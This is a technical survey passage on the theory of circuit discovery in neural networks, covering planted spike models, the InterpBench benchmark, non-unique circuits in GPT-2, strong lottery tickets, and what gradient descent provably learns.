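A circuit normally runs through several weight matrices, and these share information. Suppose that the circuit's neurons in a middle layer receive a spike of strength $\lambda$ from the layer below and send one of the same strength to the layer above. Placing the two matrices side by side, with one transposed so that each row belongs to a middle neuron, gives an $n\times2n$ matrix with a single spike of strength $\sqrt2\,\lambda$. The extra noise raises the spectral threshold from 1 to $2^{1/4}\approx1.19$, so $\lambda$ only has to exceed $1.19/1.41\approx0.84$. For a long chain of layers, a similar calculation gives about 0.71. Depth therefore lowers the required strength only by a constant factor, and this method cannot detect a spike of strength 0.2 in any layer.

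Stronger guarantees exist for networks that are sparse throughout. Arora, Bhaskara and colleagues (2013), in *Provable Bounds for Learning Some Deep Representations*, study a network that generates data from the top down. A few randomly chosen units in the top layer are active. Each unit connects to about $d$ random units in the layer below, with random weights. A unit in the middle layers becomes active if its weighted sum is positive, while units in the bottom layer output their weighted sums directly. The algorithm recovers the network one layer at a time, using only samples of the bottom layer.

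1. Find pairs of units that are often active together. Such a pair probably has a common parent, meaning a unit in the layer above with positive weights to both.
2. Use these pairs to reconstruct which units share which parents.
3. Run the layer in reverse to infer the parents' activations on each sample, and treat those as data for the next layer up.

For example, suppose $d=16$ and one parent in 10,000 is active at a time. By the paper's bounds, two units with a common parent are both active in at least 9 samples per 100,000, while two units without one are both active in at most about 0.3 per 100,000. Reconstructing parents from pairs is NP-complete for arbitrary graphs but provably easy when the connections are sparse and random.

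The algorithm requires the number of connections per unit to be at most $n^{0.2}$, which is 16 for a million units, and below $n^{1/(\ell+1)}$, where $\ell$ is the number of hidden layers. When all the weights are 1 or −1, it recovers them exactly in about $n^2\ell$ steps. When the weights are spread between −1 and 1, it returns a network that generates almost the same data. The proof also requires different units to affect nearly separate sets of units in the layer below. *Sparse Matrix Factorization* (2013) proves a related result for linear networks, whose layers multiply into a single matrix. Given only that matrix, its algorithm recovers the individual layers if the depth and the number of connections per unit are both below about $n^{1/6}$, which is 10 for a million units.

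In both theorems the sparse structure is the whole network, so neither covers a sparse circuit hidden among dense random weights. The ideal learner of Barbier and colleagues handles dense random networks, but it reconstructs every weight and doesn't pick out a circuit. None of these algorithms reads the individual layers' weights, although a circuit-discovery method can.

These methods are more directly useful when the components of interest aren't neurons. Dictionary learning assumes that each vector of activations is a sum of a few features, $y=Ah$, where the columns of $A$ are unknown directions and most entries of $h$ are zero. It tries to recover $A$ from many examples of $y$, even when there are more features than neurons. Arora and colleagues describe their single-layer step as a nonlinear version of this problem. They report that the first provable guarantees for dictionaries with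 more features than neurons appeared in 2013, and that these allowed at most $\sqrt n$ features to be active at once among $n$ neurons, or 100 for a layer of 10,000. They add that even when $A$ is known, working out which features are active seems to require "random-like" directions that overlap very little. Features that training has made similar would violate that condition.

### Circuits that share neurons

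Theoretical work on several planted blocks usually assumes that they don't overlap. *Statistical-Computational Tradeoffs in Planted Problems and Submatrix Localization* (2014), for example, assumes that no two blocks share a row or column. Circuits in a real network may well share neurons, and a small calculation shows how this changes the problem.

Plant two circuits of equal strength $\lambda$ that share a fraction $q$ of their neurons in each layer. The combined signal can be rewritten as

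$$\lambda\big(u_1v_1^{\top}+u_2v_2^{\top}\big)=\lambda(1+q)\,u_+v_+^{\top}+\lambda(1-q)\,u_-v_-^{\top},$$

where $u_+$ and $u_-$ are the sum and difference of $u_1$ and $u_2$, scaled to length 1, and likewise for $v$. The matrix therefore behaves as if it had one spike stronger than either circuit and one weaker.

With $\lambda=0.8$, neither circuit would show in the singular values by itself. If they share half their neurons, the stronger combined spike is 1.2, above the threshold, so sharing makes the pair easier to detect. With $\lambda=1.5$, each circuit would be visible by itself, but sharing half their neurons turns them into spikes of 2.25 and 0.75. The spectrum then shows only the stronger spike, and its singular vectors mark the neurons of both circuits together. The shared neurons have entries twice as large as the others, so a researcher could tell which neurons the circuits share.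 The stronger spike doesn't show how to divide the remaining neurons between the circuits, because that information is in the weaker one.

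## Do discovery methods recover a built-in circuit, and is there only one to find?

The planted models of the last section are mathematical, but researchers also build working transformers around known circuits. Running a discovery method on such a transformer shows whether the method finds the right components. It also raises the question of whether the network contains only one correct circuit, which the planted models mostly settle by assumption.

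### Networks built around a known circuit

RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. Tracr compiles a RASP program into transformer weights, so the programmer knows which component carries out each step. But the compiled networks don't look much like trained ones, because most of their weights and activations are zero.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, therefore train new transformers to follow the same programs with more ordinary weights. They assign each step $V$ of the program to a component $c(V)$ of the new transformer, such as a randomly chosen attention head in the same layer. Training then applies activation patching to both networks. For two inputs $b$ and $s$, let $P_{V\leftarrow s}(b)$ be the compiled network's output on $b$ when step $V$ takes the value it would have on $s$, and let $T_{c\leftarrow s}(b)$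 be the new transformer's output when component $c$ does the same. Besides the usual loss on the task, training minimises two mismatches,

$$\ell\big(P_{V\leftarrow s}(b),\,T_{c(V)\leftarrow s}(b)\big)\quad\text{and}\quad \ell\big(y_b,\,T_{u\leftarrow s}(b)\big),$$

where $y_b$ is the correct output on $b$ and $u$ is any component outside the circuit. The first term makes the assigned components carry out the program's steps, and the second makes every other component irrelevant.

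The second term is necessary. Suppose the program computes $3x+2$ and the component assigned to it does so, while two others add $x$ and $-x$ to the output. These additions cancel, so the network's output is always correct, and patching the assigned component has exactly the intended effect. But patching either of the other two also changes the output, so the assigned component isn't the whole circuit.

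The benchmark contains 86 small transformers, 85 built from RASP programs and one from a simplified version of GPT-2's name-completion circuit. Patching and mean ablation confirm that components outside the circuit hardly matter. Zero ablation doesn't, because it also removes any constant that those components may contribute and that later parts of the network rely on. The built-in circuit is therefore correct only for some kinds of ablation.

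These networks also lack one difficulty of the planted models, whose circuits sit among random weights that produce noise. Training has stopped the parts outside an InterpBench circuit from affecting the output, and each network performs only one task. Failure on the benchmark is therefore a bad sign for a method, but success is only weak evidence that it would work on a language model.

### Which methods find it

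Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on 16 of the networks. Three were ACDC, edge attribution patching, and a version of attribution patching with integrated gradients, which averages the derivative over several points instead of measuring it at one. The other two were forms of subnetwork probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which parts of the network to keep. One form selects neurons and heads, and the other selects connections.

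ACDC did best overall, although its lead over attribution with integrated gradients was not statistically significant. Plain attribution did poorly. Its scores depend on the derivative at one point, and the derivatives in these networks were very small, possibly because training had continued until every patching test succeeded. ACDC measures the effect of each removal directly, so small derivatives don't distort its results. On one network, however, every method except plain attribution beat ACDC.

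These comparisons use the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is roughly the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen connection in the circuit above a randomly chosen one outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained a graph neural network to predict circuits, using 25 networks whose circuits are known. Its inputs are a transformer's connections, with activations and gradients from pairs of prompts. On 16 other networks, its median AUROC was 0.946. When they removed the links that let it combine information from different connections, the median fell to 0.926. An existing explanation method, which they adapted to circuits and fitted to each network separately, reached 0.950.

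The graph network is a learned average-case algorithm, because it was trained on samples from a distribution of instances and only has to work on new samples from the same distribution. Its success suggests that circuits in this distribution leave recognisable traces, but the distribution contains only small networks produced by one training recipe.

A score of 0.946 can still be far from exact recovery. It means that, on average, a circuit connection ranks below about 5.4% of the connections outside the circuit. If a network has 50 circuit connections and 1,000 others, an average of 54 wrong connections rank above each circuit connection, which is more than the whole circuit contains. A few badly ranked circuit connections could account for most of this average, so a typical one may rank higher.

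### Working circuits that may not be the built-in one

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well discovered circuits behave instead of how many connections they get right. It tested four methods on ten InterpBench networks and on four tasks with published circuits in ordinary language models. Each method ran 30 times per task and had to return a circuit the same size as the known one. The table gives the percentage of unseen prompts on which a circuit gave the full network's answer when activations outside the circuit were patched. For the year-comparison task, it gives the percentage of acceptable answers instead.

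| Task | Known circuit | Attribution | With integrated gradients | ACDC | Connection-level probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | 99.0 | 90.5 | 98.1 | 94.7 | 85.6 |
| Year comparison | 99.7 | 95.8 | 99.7 | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| Python documentation | 34.0 | 27.9 | 34.5 | 36.0 | 37.2 |
| Acronyms | 87.7 | 84.3 | 83.0 | 85.5 | **33.1** |
| InterpBench 97 | 100 | **25.8** | 100 | 97.2 | 100 |
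| InterpBench 113 | 99.9 | **59.1** | 100 | 97.8 | 97.5 |
| Other eight InterpBench tasks | 97.3–99.9 | 95.7–99.7 | 99.7–100 | 96.6–99.4 | 93.9–99.9 |

Plain attribution failed on two InterpBench networks where integrated gradients succeeded. Probing failed on the acronym task, the only one where the circuit consists of whole heads instead of connections. On the documentation task, no circuit did well, not even the published one.

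On all ten InterpBench networks, the circuits found by attribution with integrated gradients scored as well as the built-in circuit or slightly better. These scores don't measure overlap with the built-in circuit, so the method may have found the built-in connections or others that work equally well. A method that maximises agreement would not favour the built-in circuit over one that scores higher.

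Geng and colleagues also found that a common faithfulness score can rank the worse of two circuits higher. The score measures how closely a circuit's output probabilities match the full network's. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits from the same method and counted the pairs in which the circuit with the better score gave the network's answer less often on new prompts. With patched activations, this happened in 13% to 24% of pairs on the four language-model tasks, depending on the method. Most reversals were small, with an average loss of 0.9 to 2 percentage points for each method, on a test set of only 100 prompts.

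Zero ablation caused much larger errors. On one InterpBench network, an altered circuit got a better zero-ablation score than the built-in one in 72% of comparisons, and the better-scoring circuits agreed with the network 61 percentage points less often. Setting components outside the circuit to zero gives those inside it inputs that they never normally receive, and an altered circuit may happen to be disrupted less by them.

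Geng and colleagues tested this explanation on 100 misranked pairs by restoring some of the original signals outside the circuits. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs. They allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, so some corrections may have been due to chance, but they confirmed each one on new prompts.

### Counting the circuits in small networks

In a small enough network, researchers can count every faithful circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network has 18 connections, so it has at most 262,144 circuits. When they ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, 85 computed XOR perfectly.

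They then tried to explain each of the 85 circuits by labelling its neurons with logic gates. A labelling was valid if each neuron's activations were consistent with its gate. On average a circuit had 535.8 valid labellings, which makes about 45,500 explanations of one tiny network. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

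These totals exaggerate the ambiguity because they include circuits with unnecessary parts. The four-unit XOR network in the first section has six faithful circuits, but each contains one of the two minimum circuits. Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the sparsest circuits still left more than one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. A large model that has to fit many tasks into its weights may therefore allow fewer explanations than these examples suggest.

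The ambiguity extends beyond logic gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, with 21 connections, contained 3,209 circuits that each reproduced those layers' output.

### Does GPT-2 have one circuit or many?

Two 2026 studies of the name-completion task seem to give opposite answers. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* describes two circuits in GPT-2 with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Each answers every test prompt correctly with all other connections set to zero, but they share only 96 connections. The method finds the first circuit by learning which connections to keep, then repeats the search with a penalty for every connection already used. Over 20 such runs, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit. Even without the penalty, the circuits from 20 runs with different random starting points had only 20 connections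 in common.

The paper describes this overlap as close to chance, but it is about twice what chance would give. GPT-2 has about 32,500 possible connections in this analysis, so two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. There is also some evidence that the circuits share a common core. A chain of just three connections gets 86.7% of the prompts right. Removing all three from circuits found earlier cut their average accuracy to about 52%, which is near guessing, and searches that had to avoid all three found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy. But there were good circuits without those connections for each of the task's two sentence patterns separately.

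He and colleagues instead found a unique answer. They repeated the first section's exhaustive search over subsets of 14 heads on five more GPT-2 models, which were trained with a different recipe and differ from each other only in random seed. In all six models, exactly one set passed the transplant test more than 90% of the time at the smallest size where any did. This set has three heads in OpenAI's GPT-2 small and two in each of the other models, where no other pair among all 144 heads passed. The trio is less certain to be unique, because the search covered only 364 of the 487,344 possible trios. Its success rate was 90.5%, so a slightly higher threshold would exclude it.

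The two studies are compatible because *All Circuits Lead to Rome* searches far more candidates and applies a looser standard. It chooses among 32,500 connections, switches off everything else and accepts any sparse circuit that scores the right name above the wrong one. He et al. choose among 144 heads, leave the rest of the model running and require the smallest possible set.

A stricter standard does reduce the variety of circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* tested a method that learns which connections to keep. The least similar pair of circuits shared 6% of their combined connections when circuits only had to favour the right name, and 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word.

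*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three runs with different seeds and examples produced circuits with at least 80% overlap. This shows that the method is stable, but it doesn't prove that the circuit is unique, because a method can be stable by always finding the same one of many working circuits.

The circuit also varies between networks that behave alike. He et al. trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. All reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The five GPT-2 models with different seeds each rely on a different pair of heads. A theorem therefore can't specify one circuit per task, and a discovery algorithm has to use each network's weights or activations.

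### Random networks already contain working circuits

A network may contain a working circuit even before it is trained. The *strong lottery ticket hypothesis* is that a large enough network with random weights contains a subnetwork that already performs well. (The original lottery ticket hypothesis concerned subnetworks that still need training.) In an early experiment, researchers pruned a large image classifier with random weights and matched the accuracy of a smaller, fully trained one.

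Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, prove a precise version. Consider all ReLU networks $f$ with $l$ layers of width at most $d$, no biases and weight matrices that never lengthen a vector. Draw one network $g$ with $2l$ layers and independent weights uniform between −1 and 1, and make its widest layers about

$$C\,d\,\log\frac{d^2l}{\min(\varepsilon,\delta)}$$

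neurons wide, for some constant $C$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, one can turn $g$ into a close copy of any such $f$ by setting some of its weights to zero. The copy's output differs from $f(x)$ by less than $\varepsilon$ for every input $x$ of length at most 1. Previous work by Malach and others needed a width of about $d^5l^2/\varepsilon^2$. The logarithmic factor is close to the best possible for shallow networks.

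The proof comes down to adding up random numbers. Suppose the target network has a weight of 0.29, and the random network offers the numbers

$$0.62,\quad -0.35,\quad 0.18,\quad -0.81,\quad 0.47 .$$

The closest single number is 0.18. But $0.62-0.81+0.47=0.28$ and $-0.35+0.18+0.47=0.30$, so two different subsets come within 0.01 of the target.

A set of $n$ random numbers has $2^n$ subsets, whose sums mostly fall within a few multiples of $\sqrt n$ of zero. With 20 numbers, about 450 subsets are expected to come within 0.001 of the target, and with 30 numbers about 380,000. Getting that close with a single number would take about 1,000 draws. Lueker made this argument rigorous by proving that the same set of about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ random numbers is enough to approximate every target between −0.5 and 0.5 to within $\varepsilon$.

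In a network, each random number is the product of two weights along a path through a hidden neuron. Pensia and colleagues use $wx=\mathrm{ReLU}(wx)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-wx)$ to treat positive and negative inputs separately. For each target weight, they set aside a group of paths and keep the subset whose products add up to that weight. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (2025) extends the theorem to attention heads and transformers.

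The first section's counting argument for several circuits in one trained network uses the same arithmetic, but replaces the random numbers with the connections' contributions to the output.

### Finding a lottery ticket

Pensia and colleagues note that finding these subnetworks is NP-hard in general. In their construction, however, the search is easy if one knows the target's weights. Each weight has its own group of about $\log(d^2l/\varepsilon)$ random numbers, so one can search each group separately and combine the results. Trying every subset of a group takes a number of steps polynomial in $d$, $l$ and $1/\varepsilon$. This follows from the proof but is not a published theorem about circuit discovery.

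This is the kind of average-case result needed here, because random weights make an NP-hard search easy by supplying far more solutions than necessary. But the task differs from circuit discovery. The subnetwork imitates an outside target rather than the random network that contains it, so it isn't a faithful circuit. The search also isn't designed to find the smallest subnetwork.

In practice, the search can succeed even without a target network to copy. The edge-popup algorithm gives every connection a score, keeps the connections with the highest scores and adjusts the scores by gradient descent, while the weights stay at their random values. *Double-Scoring* (2026) modifies this algorithm and reports that it reliably finds strong tickets with about as much computation as ordinary training.

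This procedure closely resembles the circuit-discovery methods that learn which connections to keep. Applied to a random network, it produces a working subnetwork just by selecting connections. When a similar method finds a sparse working circuit in a trained network, the circuit's performance could therefore come partly from training and partly from the selection, so it doesn't prove that training built the circuit.

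*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) shows that other small adjustments can have the same effect. It trained only the input and output embeddings, which translate between words and activations, and left everything in between random. The transformers could still perform a range of tasks and write grammatical but largely meaningless text.

### How much can selection explain?

There are about $2^{7,200}$ ways to select 1,158 of 32,500 connections. If each of these circuits answered two-way questions by independent coin flips, about one in $2^T$ would get all $T$ questions right, so some should be perfect by chance on any test with fewer than about 7,200 questions. This estimate is rough because real circuits don't behave like independent coins, but it shows that a high score on a few hundred prompts proves little when the search can choose among so many circuits.

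The three-connection chain is much harder to explain this way, because there are only about $2^{42}$ ways to choose three connections. There are about $2^{13}$ pairs of heads, and He and colleagues tested them on 2,048 pairs of prompts. Their small sets of heads are therefore stronger evidence of structure that training created.

Selection can also do less when it has to keep or remove whole heads or neurons. *Polynomially Over-Parameterized Convolutional Neural Networks Contain Structured Strong Winning Lottery Tickets* (2023) explains that the one-number theorem doesn't transfer well to this case, because applying it directly would take exponentially many random numbers. A neuron with 100 incoming weights has to match 100 numbers at once. Matching each to within 1% takes at least $100\log_2 100\approx660$ yes/no choices, compared with about seven for a single weight. Multidimensional versions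 of the theorem get closer to this minimum, and the paper uses its own version to prove that wide random convolutional networks still contain winning tickets that can be found by removing whole structures.

Small circuits are harder to obtain by selection as well. There are about 75 million ways to choose 5 of 100 numbers, only slightly more than the ways to choose a subset of any size from 26 numbers. *On the Sparsity of the Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Natale, Ferré and Giambartolomei, 2024) proves a nearly exact bound on how many random numbers are needed when the subset's size is fixed. Under this bound, a sparser ticket requires a larger random network.

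The obvious control is to run the same discovery method on an untrained network. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) did this for features, which are small groups of activations that respond to one concept. None of 175 candidate features passed its test in untrained versions of two language models, but 11 passed in a third. This is reassuring for that method, but the experiment did not search over thousands of connections. A circuit-discovery paper would need its own control, with the same number of components, the same prompts and the same amount of optimisation.

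### What should a planted theory recover?

A theorem could require an algorithm to return the planted circuit itself. This is reasonable only if the network contains no other circuit that meets the same conditions. Let $N$ be the number of components, and let $p_k$ be the probability that a random set of $k$ components is faithful by accident. The expected number of accidental circuits of size $k$ is

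$$\binom{N}{k}\,p_k .$$

If this is far below one, almost certainly no circuit of that size succeeds independently of the planted components. For three of GPT-2's 144 heads, $p_k$ would have to be well below one in 487,344. For 1,158 connections, it would have to be below $2^{-7,200}$, which no test on a few hundred two-way questions could ensure. A planted model for connections therefore needs a stricter definition of faithfulness, such as close agreement on the full output over a very large set of inputs.

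Alternatively, the theorem could accept any faithful circuit within a size limit. This makes the search easier, because accidental circuits count as successes, and it may best describe what current methods achieve. Such a theorem would be enough for someone who wants a smaller network with the same behaviour. But it would not explain how the original network works, since selection could have assembled the circuit from unrelated parts.

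The most useful goal is probably to recover a class of equivalent circuits. Recorded activations can't distinguish components that always have the same value, such as $v_2$ and $v_3$ in the third section's six-component example. A theorem could define a class $[C^*]$ that contains the planted circuit $C^*$ and every version of it with such interchangeable parts swapped. The error of a returned circuit $C$ would then be its distance from the nearest member,

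$$\min_{C'\in[C^*]}\big|\,C\,\triangle\,C'\,\big| ,$$

where $C\,\triangle\,C'$ is the set of components that belong to one circuit but not the other. Current benchmark scores compare each answer with a single built-in circuit, so they can penalise a method for returning an equivalent one.

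## What does gradient descent provably write into the weights?

The planted models of the last two sections would be more convincing if training produced the planted structure. Gradient descent, the standard learning rule, repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For some simple networks and datasets, theorists can now prove what it adds to the random starting weights.

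### One gradient step

Consider a network $f(x)=\sum_i a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x)$ with $d$ inputs, $N$ hidden neurons and activation function $\sigma$. The entries of each weight vector $w_i$ start as Gaussians with variance $1/d$, and the output weights $a_i$ as Gaussians with variance $1/N$. Given $n$ examples $x_j$ with labels $y_j$, the first step with step size $\eta$ adds to $w_i$ the vector

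$$\eta\,\frac{a_i}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} y_j\,\sigma'(w_i\cdot x_j)\,x_j ,$$

where $\sigma'$ is the slope of $\sigma$. (The formula leaves out the network's own output, which is negligible at the start.) The slope's deviations from its average $c$ push different neurons in unrelated directions, so their combined effect on the matrix is small. The average part pushes every neuron along the same vector $\hat\beta$:

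$$W_1\approx W_0+\eta\,c\,a\,\hat\beta^{\top},\qquad \hat\beta=\frac1n\sum_{j} y_jx_j .$$

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) proved this in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* for Gaussian inputs when $n$, $d$ and $N$ are large and proportional to one another. The short form here follows *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (Moniri and Hassani, 2026).

With Gaussian inputs, $\hat\beta$ estimates the linear part of the target function, with some sampling noise. Training therefore produces a spiked matrix like the one in the section on planted circuits, with $a$ and $\hat\beta$ in place of $u$ and $v$. The number of examples only has to be proportional to the input dimension, and a large enough constant step size raises the spike above the spectral threshold.

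For example, let $N=d=10{,}000$, let $\sigma$ be tanh, and let $\eta=5$. The target is $\mathrm{ReLU}(\beta_*\cdot x)$, where $\beta_*$ has length 1 and weights ten inputs equally. The formulas of Ba and colleagues give the values below. Random weights alone have a largest singular value of about 2. An overlap of 1 would mean that the spike's singular vector matches $\beta_*$ exactly.

| Examples | Spike strength | Largest singular value | Squared overlap with $\beta_*$ |
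|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.39 | 3.68 | 0.18 |
| 40,000 | 1.86 | 2.39 | 0.47 |
| 400,000 | 1.55 | 2.20 | 0.56 |

With fewer examples, the spike is larger because sampling noise lengthens $\hat\beta$, but it is less closely aligned with the target. With 40,000 examples, the singular vector's entries are about 0.22 on the ten relevant inputs and typically 0.007 on the others, so the relevant inputs are easy to identify.

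The spike involves every hidden neuron, because each neuron's share is proportional to its output weight and none of these weights is zero. The quarter of the neurons with the largest output weights carry about 72% of the squared spike, but no clear boundary separates them from the rest. Training has therefore planted a direction that involves few inputs but all the hidden neurons, whereas the earlier planted models assume a small set of hidden neurons.

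The step in this example changes the weights by only about 2% of their initial size. Ba and colleagues prove that with constant step sizes, a new output layer trained on the updated neurons still does no better than the best linear predictor. With steps proportional to $\sqrt N$, the change is comparable in size to the initial weights, and for some targets the network can do better than any linear predictor. *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step (2024)* calculates how the test error after such a step depends on the spike's strength and its alignment with the target.

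One gradient step doesn't always produce a single spike. Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023) prove in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step* that a step size that grows with the sample size can create several spikes in the matrix of activations, each corresponding to a polynomial feature. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025) finds that a rank-two matrix often approximates the gradient better than a rank-one matrix, depending on the data, the scaling of the network, the loss and the regularisation.

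### What a second step adds

Some targets have no linear part for $\hat\beta$ to estimate. For example, if $y=z^3-3z$ with $z=\beta_*\cdot x$, the average of $zy$ is zero. The first step still adds a spike, but the spike reflects only the particular sample.

Moniri and Hassani show that a second step can find $\beta_*$ if it reuses the same examples. The second step adds directions of the form

$$\frac1n\sum_j y_j\,(x_j\cdot\hat\beta)^k\,x_j .$$

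When the second step reuses the same examples, $x_j\cdot\hat\beta$ contains a multiple of $y_j$, because example $j$ helped to determine $\hat\beta$. The term with $k=2$ therefore contains $y_j^3x_j$. Although $zy$ averages to zero, $zy^3$ averages to 324, so this term points partly towards $\beta_*$. With fresh examples, the extra factor of $y_j$ is missing, and the second step, like the first, provides no information about the target.

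The step sizes determine how many directions appear. If they grow like $N^{\alpha_1}$ and $N^{\alpha_2}$, with both exponents below one half, the second step adds at most $\lfloor \alpha_2/(\tfrac12-\alpha_1)\rfloor$ new directions. In a simulation with 40,000 examples, 14,000 inputs and 20,000 hidden neurons, two singular values stood out after the second step. The larger still corresponded to the uninformative direction from the first step. The smaller one's singular vector aligned with the target only when training reused the examples.

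### Targets that a network learns in stages

Deeper networks can build complicated functions out of simpler ones they have already learned. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026) prove this in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* for functions whose inputs are each 1 or −1. Every such function is a weighted sum of products of inputs. These products are called parities because the value of a product such as $x_1x_2x_3$ depends only on whether the number of −1s among its inputs is odd or even.

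In a staircase function such as $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$, each term adds one variable to the term before. The leap of a function is the largest number of new variables that it has to add at once, so this staircase has leap 1 and $x_1+x_1x_2x_3x_4$ has leap 3. Earlier theorems based on such conditions required the number of relevant inputs to stay constant as the network grows. The hierarchical staircases of Ren, Wang and Lee can involve all the inputs. Each term must be a product of at most $D$ pieces, where a piece is a single input or another term that the same rule has already produced. With eight inputs and $D=2$, an example is

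$$(x_1x_2+x_3x_4+x_5x_6+x_7x_8)+(x_1x_2x_3x_4+x_5x_6x_7x_8)+x_1x_2\cdots x_8 ,$$

with a suitable coefficient for each group.

The method trains one layer at a time. Each layer forms every product of up to $D$ available features and starts each product's weight at zero. Training then adjusts one weight at a time to reduce the squared error. Because different parities are uncorrelated, a product's weight ends up close to zero unless the product is a term of the target. The method then sets small weights to exactly zero, and the remaining products become features for the next layer.

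With 1,024 inputs, the same kind of target has 1,023 terms. Each layer tests about 2.1 million products, out of roughly $10^{308}$ parities that could occur in the target. For constant $D$, the network size, number of examples and running time are all polynomial in the number of inputs, the depth, the number of terms and the inverse of the smallest coefficient.

The finished circuit is easy to read because each nonzero weight belongs to a known product of earlier features, and multiplying these out layer by layer gives a list of the target's terms. Constant-depth networks with smooth activations and moderate weights can't approximate this target, so the terms have to build up over many layers.

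### Hierarchical data

The structure may also lie in how the data are generated. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) studies data that a simple grammar generates from the label. The label expands into a short group of symbols, each symbol expands into another group, and so on for $L$ levels. Every symbol has $m$ possible expansions, and no two symbols share an expansion. The network receives only the bottom row of symbols and the label.

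Suppose that the hidden symbol P expands to "ab" or "cd", while Q expands to "ac" or "bd". The groups "ab" and "cd" are synonyms, because replacing one with the other doesn't affect the label. If 70% of the texts that start with P have the first label, then so do 70% of those that start with "ab" and 70% of those that start with "cd". Training each layer to predict the label from the first group at its level makes the layer map every group to its label probabilities. Synonyms therefore get nearly the same output, and groups that aren't synonyms get different outputs if their label probabilities differ. Ren, Dandi and colleagues prove that these probabilities usually differ when the expansions are random.

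Training needs about $m^L$ examples, apart from smaller factors, because the label probabilities of bottom-level groups that aren't synonyms differ by only about $m^{-L/2}$, and detecting a difference that small takes about that many examples. If symbols are grouped in pairs, with $m=4$ and $L=10$, an input has 1,024 symbols and training takes about a million examples, compared with a heuristic estimate of $4^{1024}$ for shallow networks.

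A researcher can read out what a layer has learned by running it on every group that occurs at its level and clustering the outputs. This reveals which groups are synonyms but not the exact grammar, which nobody can recover in general without seeing the intermediate symbols. The clusters also don't show which of the layer's components are responsible for what it does. Each layer passes its input through many fixed random features before applying the trained weights, and the proof doesn't single out a small set of those features.

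### A causal graph in the attention weights

Theorems about attention show more directly what training learns. For each position in a sequence, an attention head assigns weights to other positions and copies a weighted average of their contents. *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a layer of $K$ heads can recover a graph in which a position depends on $K$ earlier ones. It builds on a theorem in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) about graphs in which each position depends on at most one earlier position.

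In the one-parent task, every sequence shares the same graph but has its own random table of probabilities for a symbol given its parent. The network must predict what follows the last symbol, which it can do by finding earlier positions whose parent was that same symbol. Finding them requires the graph. At the start of training, the signal that strengthens attention from position $i$ to its parent equals the $\chi^2$-mutual information between the two, a measure of statistical dependence. Nichani and colleagues prove that the signal for any other position is weaker, because information about position $i$ can only decrease along the path through its parent.

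As an example, suppose sequences are built from two symbols and each position's parent is the one before. Each symbol matches its parent 90% of the time in half the sequences and 10% of the time in the other half. Their formula gives a signal of 0.64 for the parent, 0 for the grandparent and 0.41 for the great-grandparent. The grandparent's signal is 0 because the two kinds of sequence cancel. Attention to the parent grows fastest and ends close to 1, so taking the largest attention weight in each row recovers the graph. On this kind of chain, the trained network is an induction head, a circuit that continues patterns by looking up earlier occurrences. The network also predicts well on sequences with probability tables unlike those in training.

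When a symbol has several parents, all the heads might learn the same one. Cheng and colleagues prevent this with a training objective that ties each head to a different statistical relationship between parent and child, so their theorem doesn't apply to ordinary next-symbol prediction. In experiments by Nichani and colleagues, different heads did learn different parents when trained on ordinary prediction, but no one has proved why.

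### From learnability to legibility

These theorems suggest why circuits in trained networks might be easy to find. Gradient descent builds a circuit only if each stage produces a signal, which is a simple average over the data. The finished circuit should then consist of small steps, each of which left a trace in the weights that an efficient algorithm can follow.

Parity functions support the first part of this argument. Suppose the target is only the product of ten inputs. With $D=2$, the method of Ren, Wang and Lee tests single inputs and products of two inputs, all of which have zero correlation with the target. It keeps none of them, so the next layer has the same candidates, even though four layers of pairwise multiplication could compute the target. If the target also included the partial products $x_1x_2$, $x_1x_2x_3$ and so on, the method would learn it easily.

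However, whether a signal exists depends on the training scheme as well as the target. The cubic target gives no useful signal in two steps if each step uses fresh examples, but it does if the second step reuses the examples from the first. A working circuit in a trained network also need not come from gradient descent, since random starting weights already contain some working circuits.

For every logic circuit of polynomial size, even one that performs encryption, Daniely constructs a label hierarchy of the kind described earlier, from which a residual network can learn to compute the circuit's function. The intermediate labels can be random majority votes over the values at each depth of the circuit, provided there are enough votes. A network trained on such votes might compute the right function without any unit that represents a single step of the circuit.

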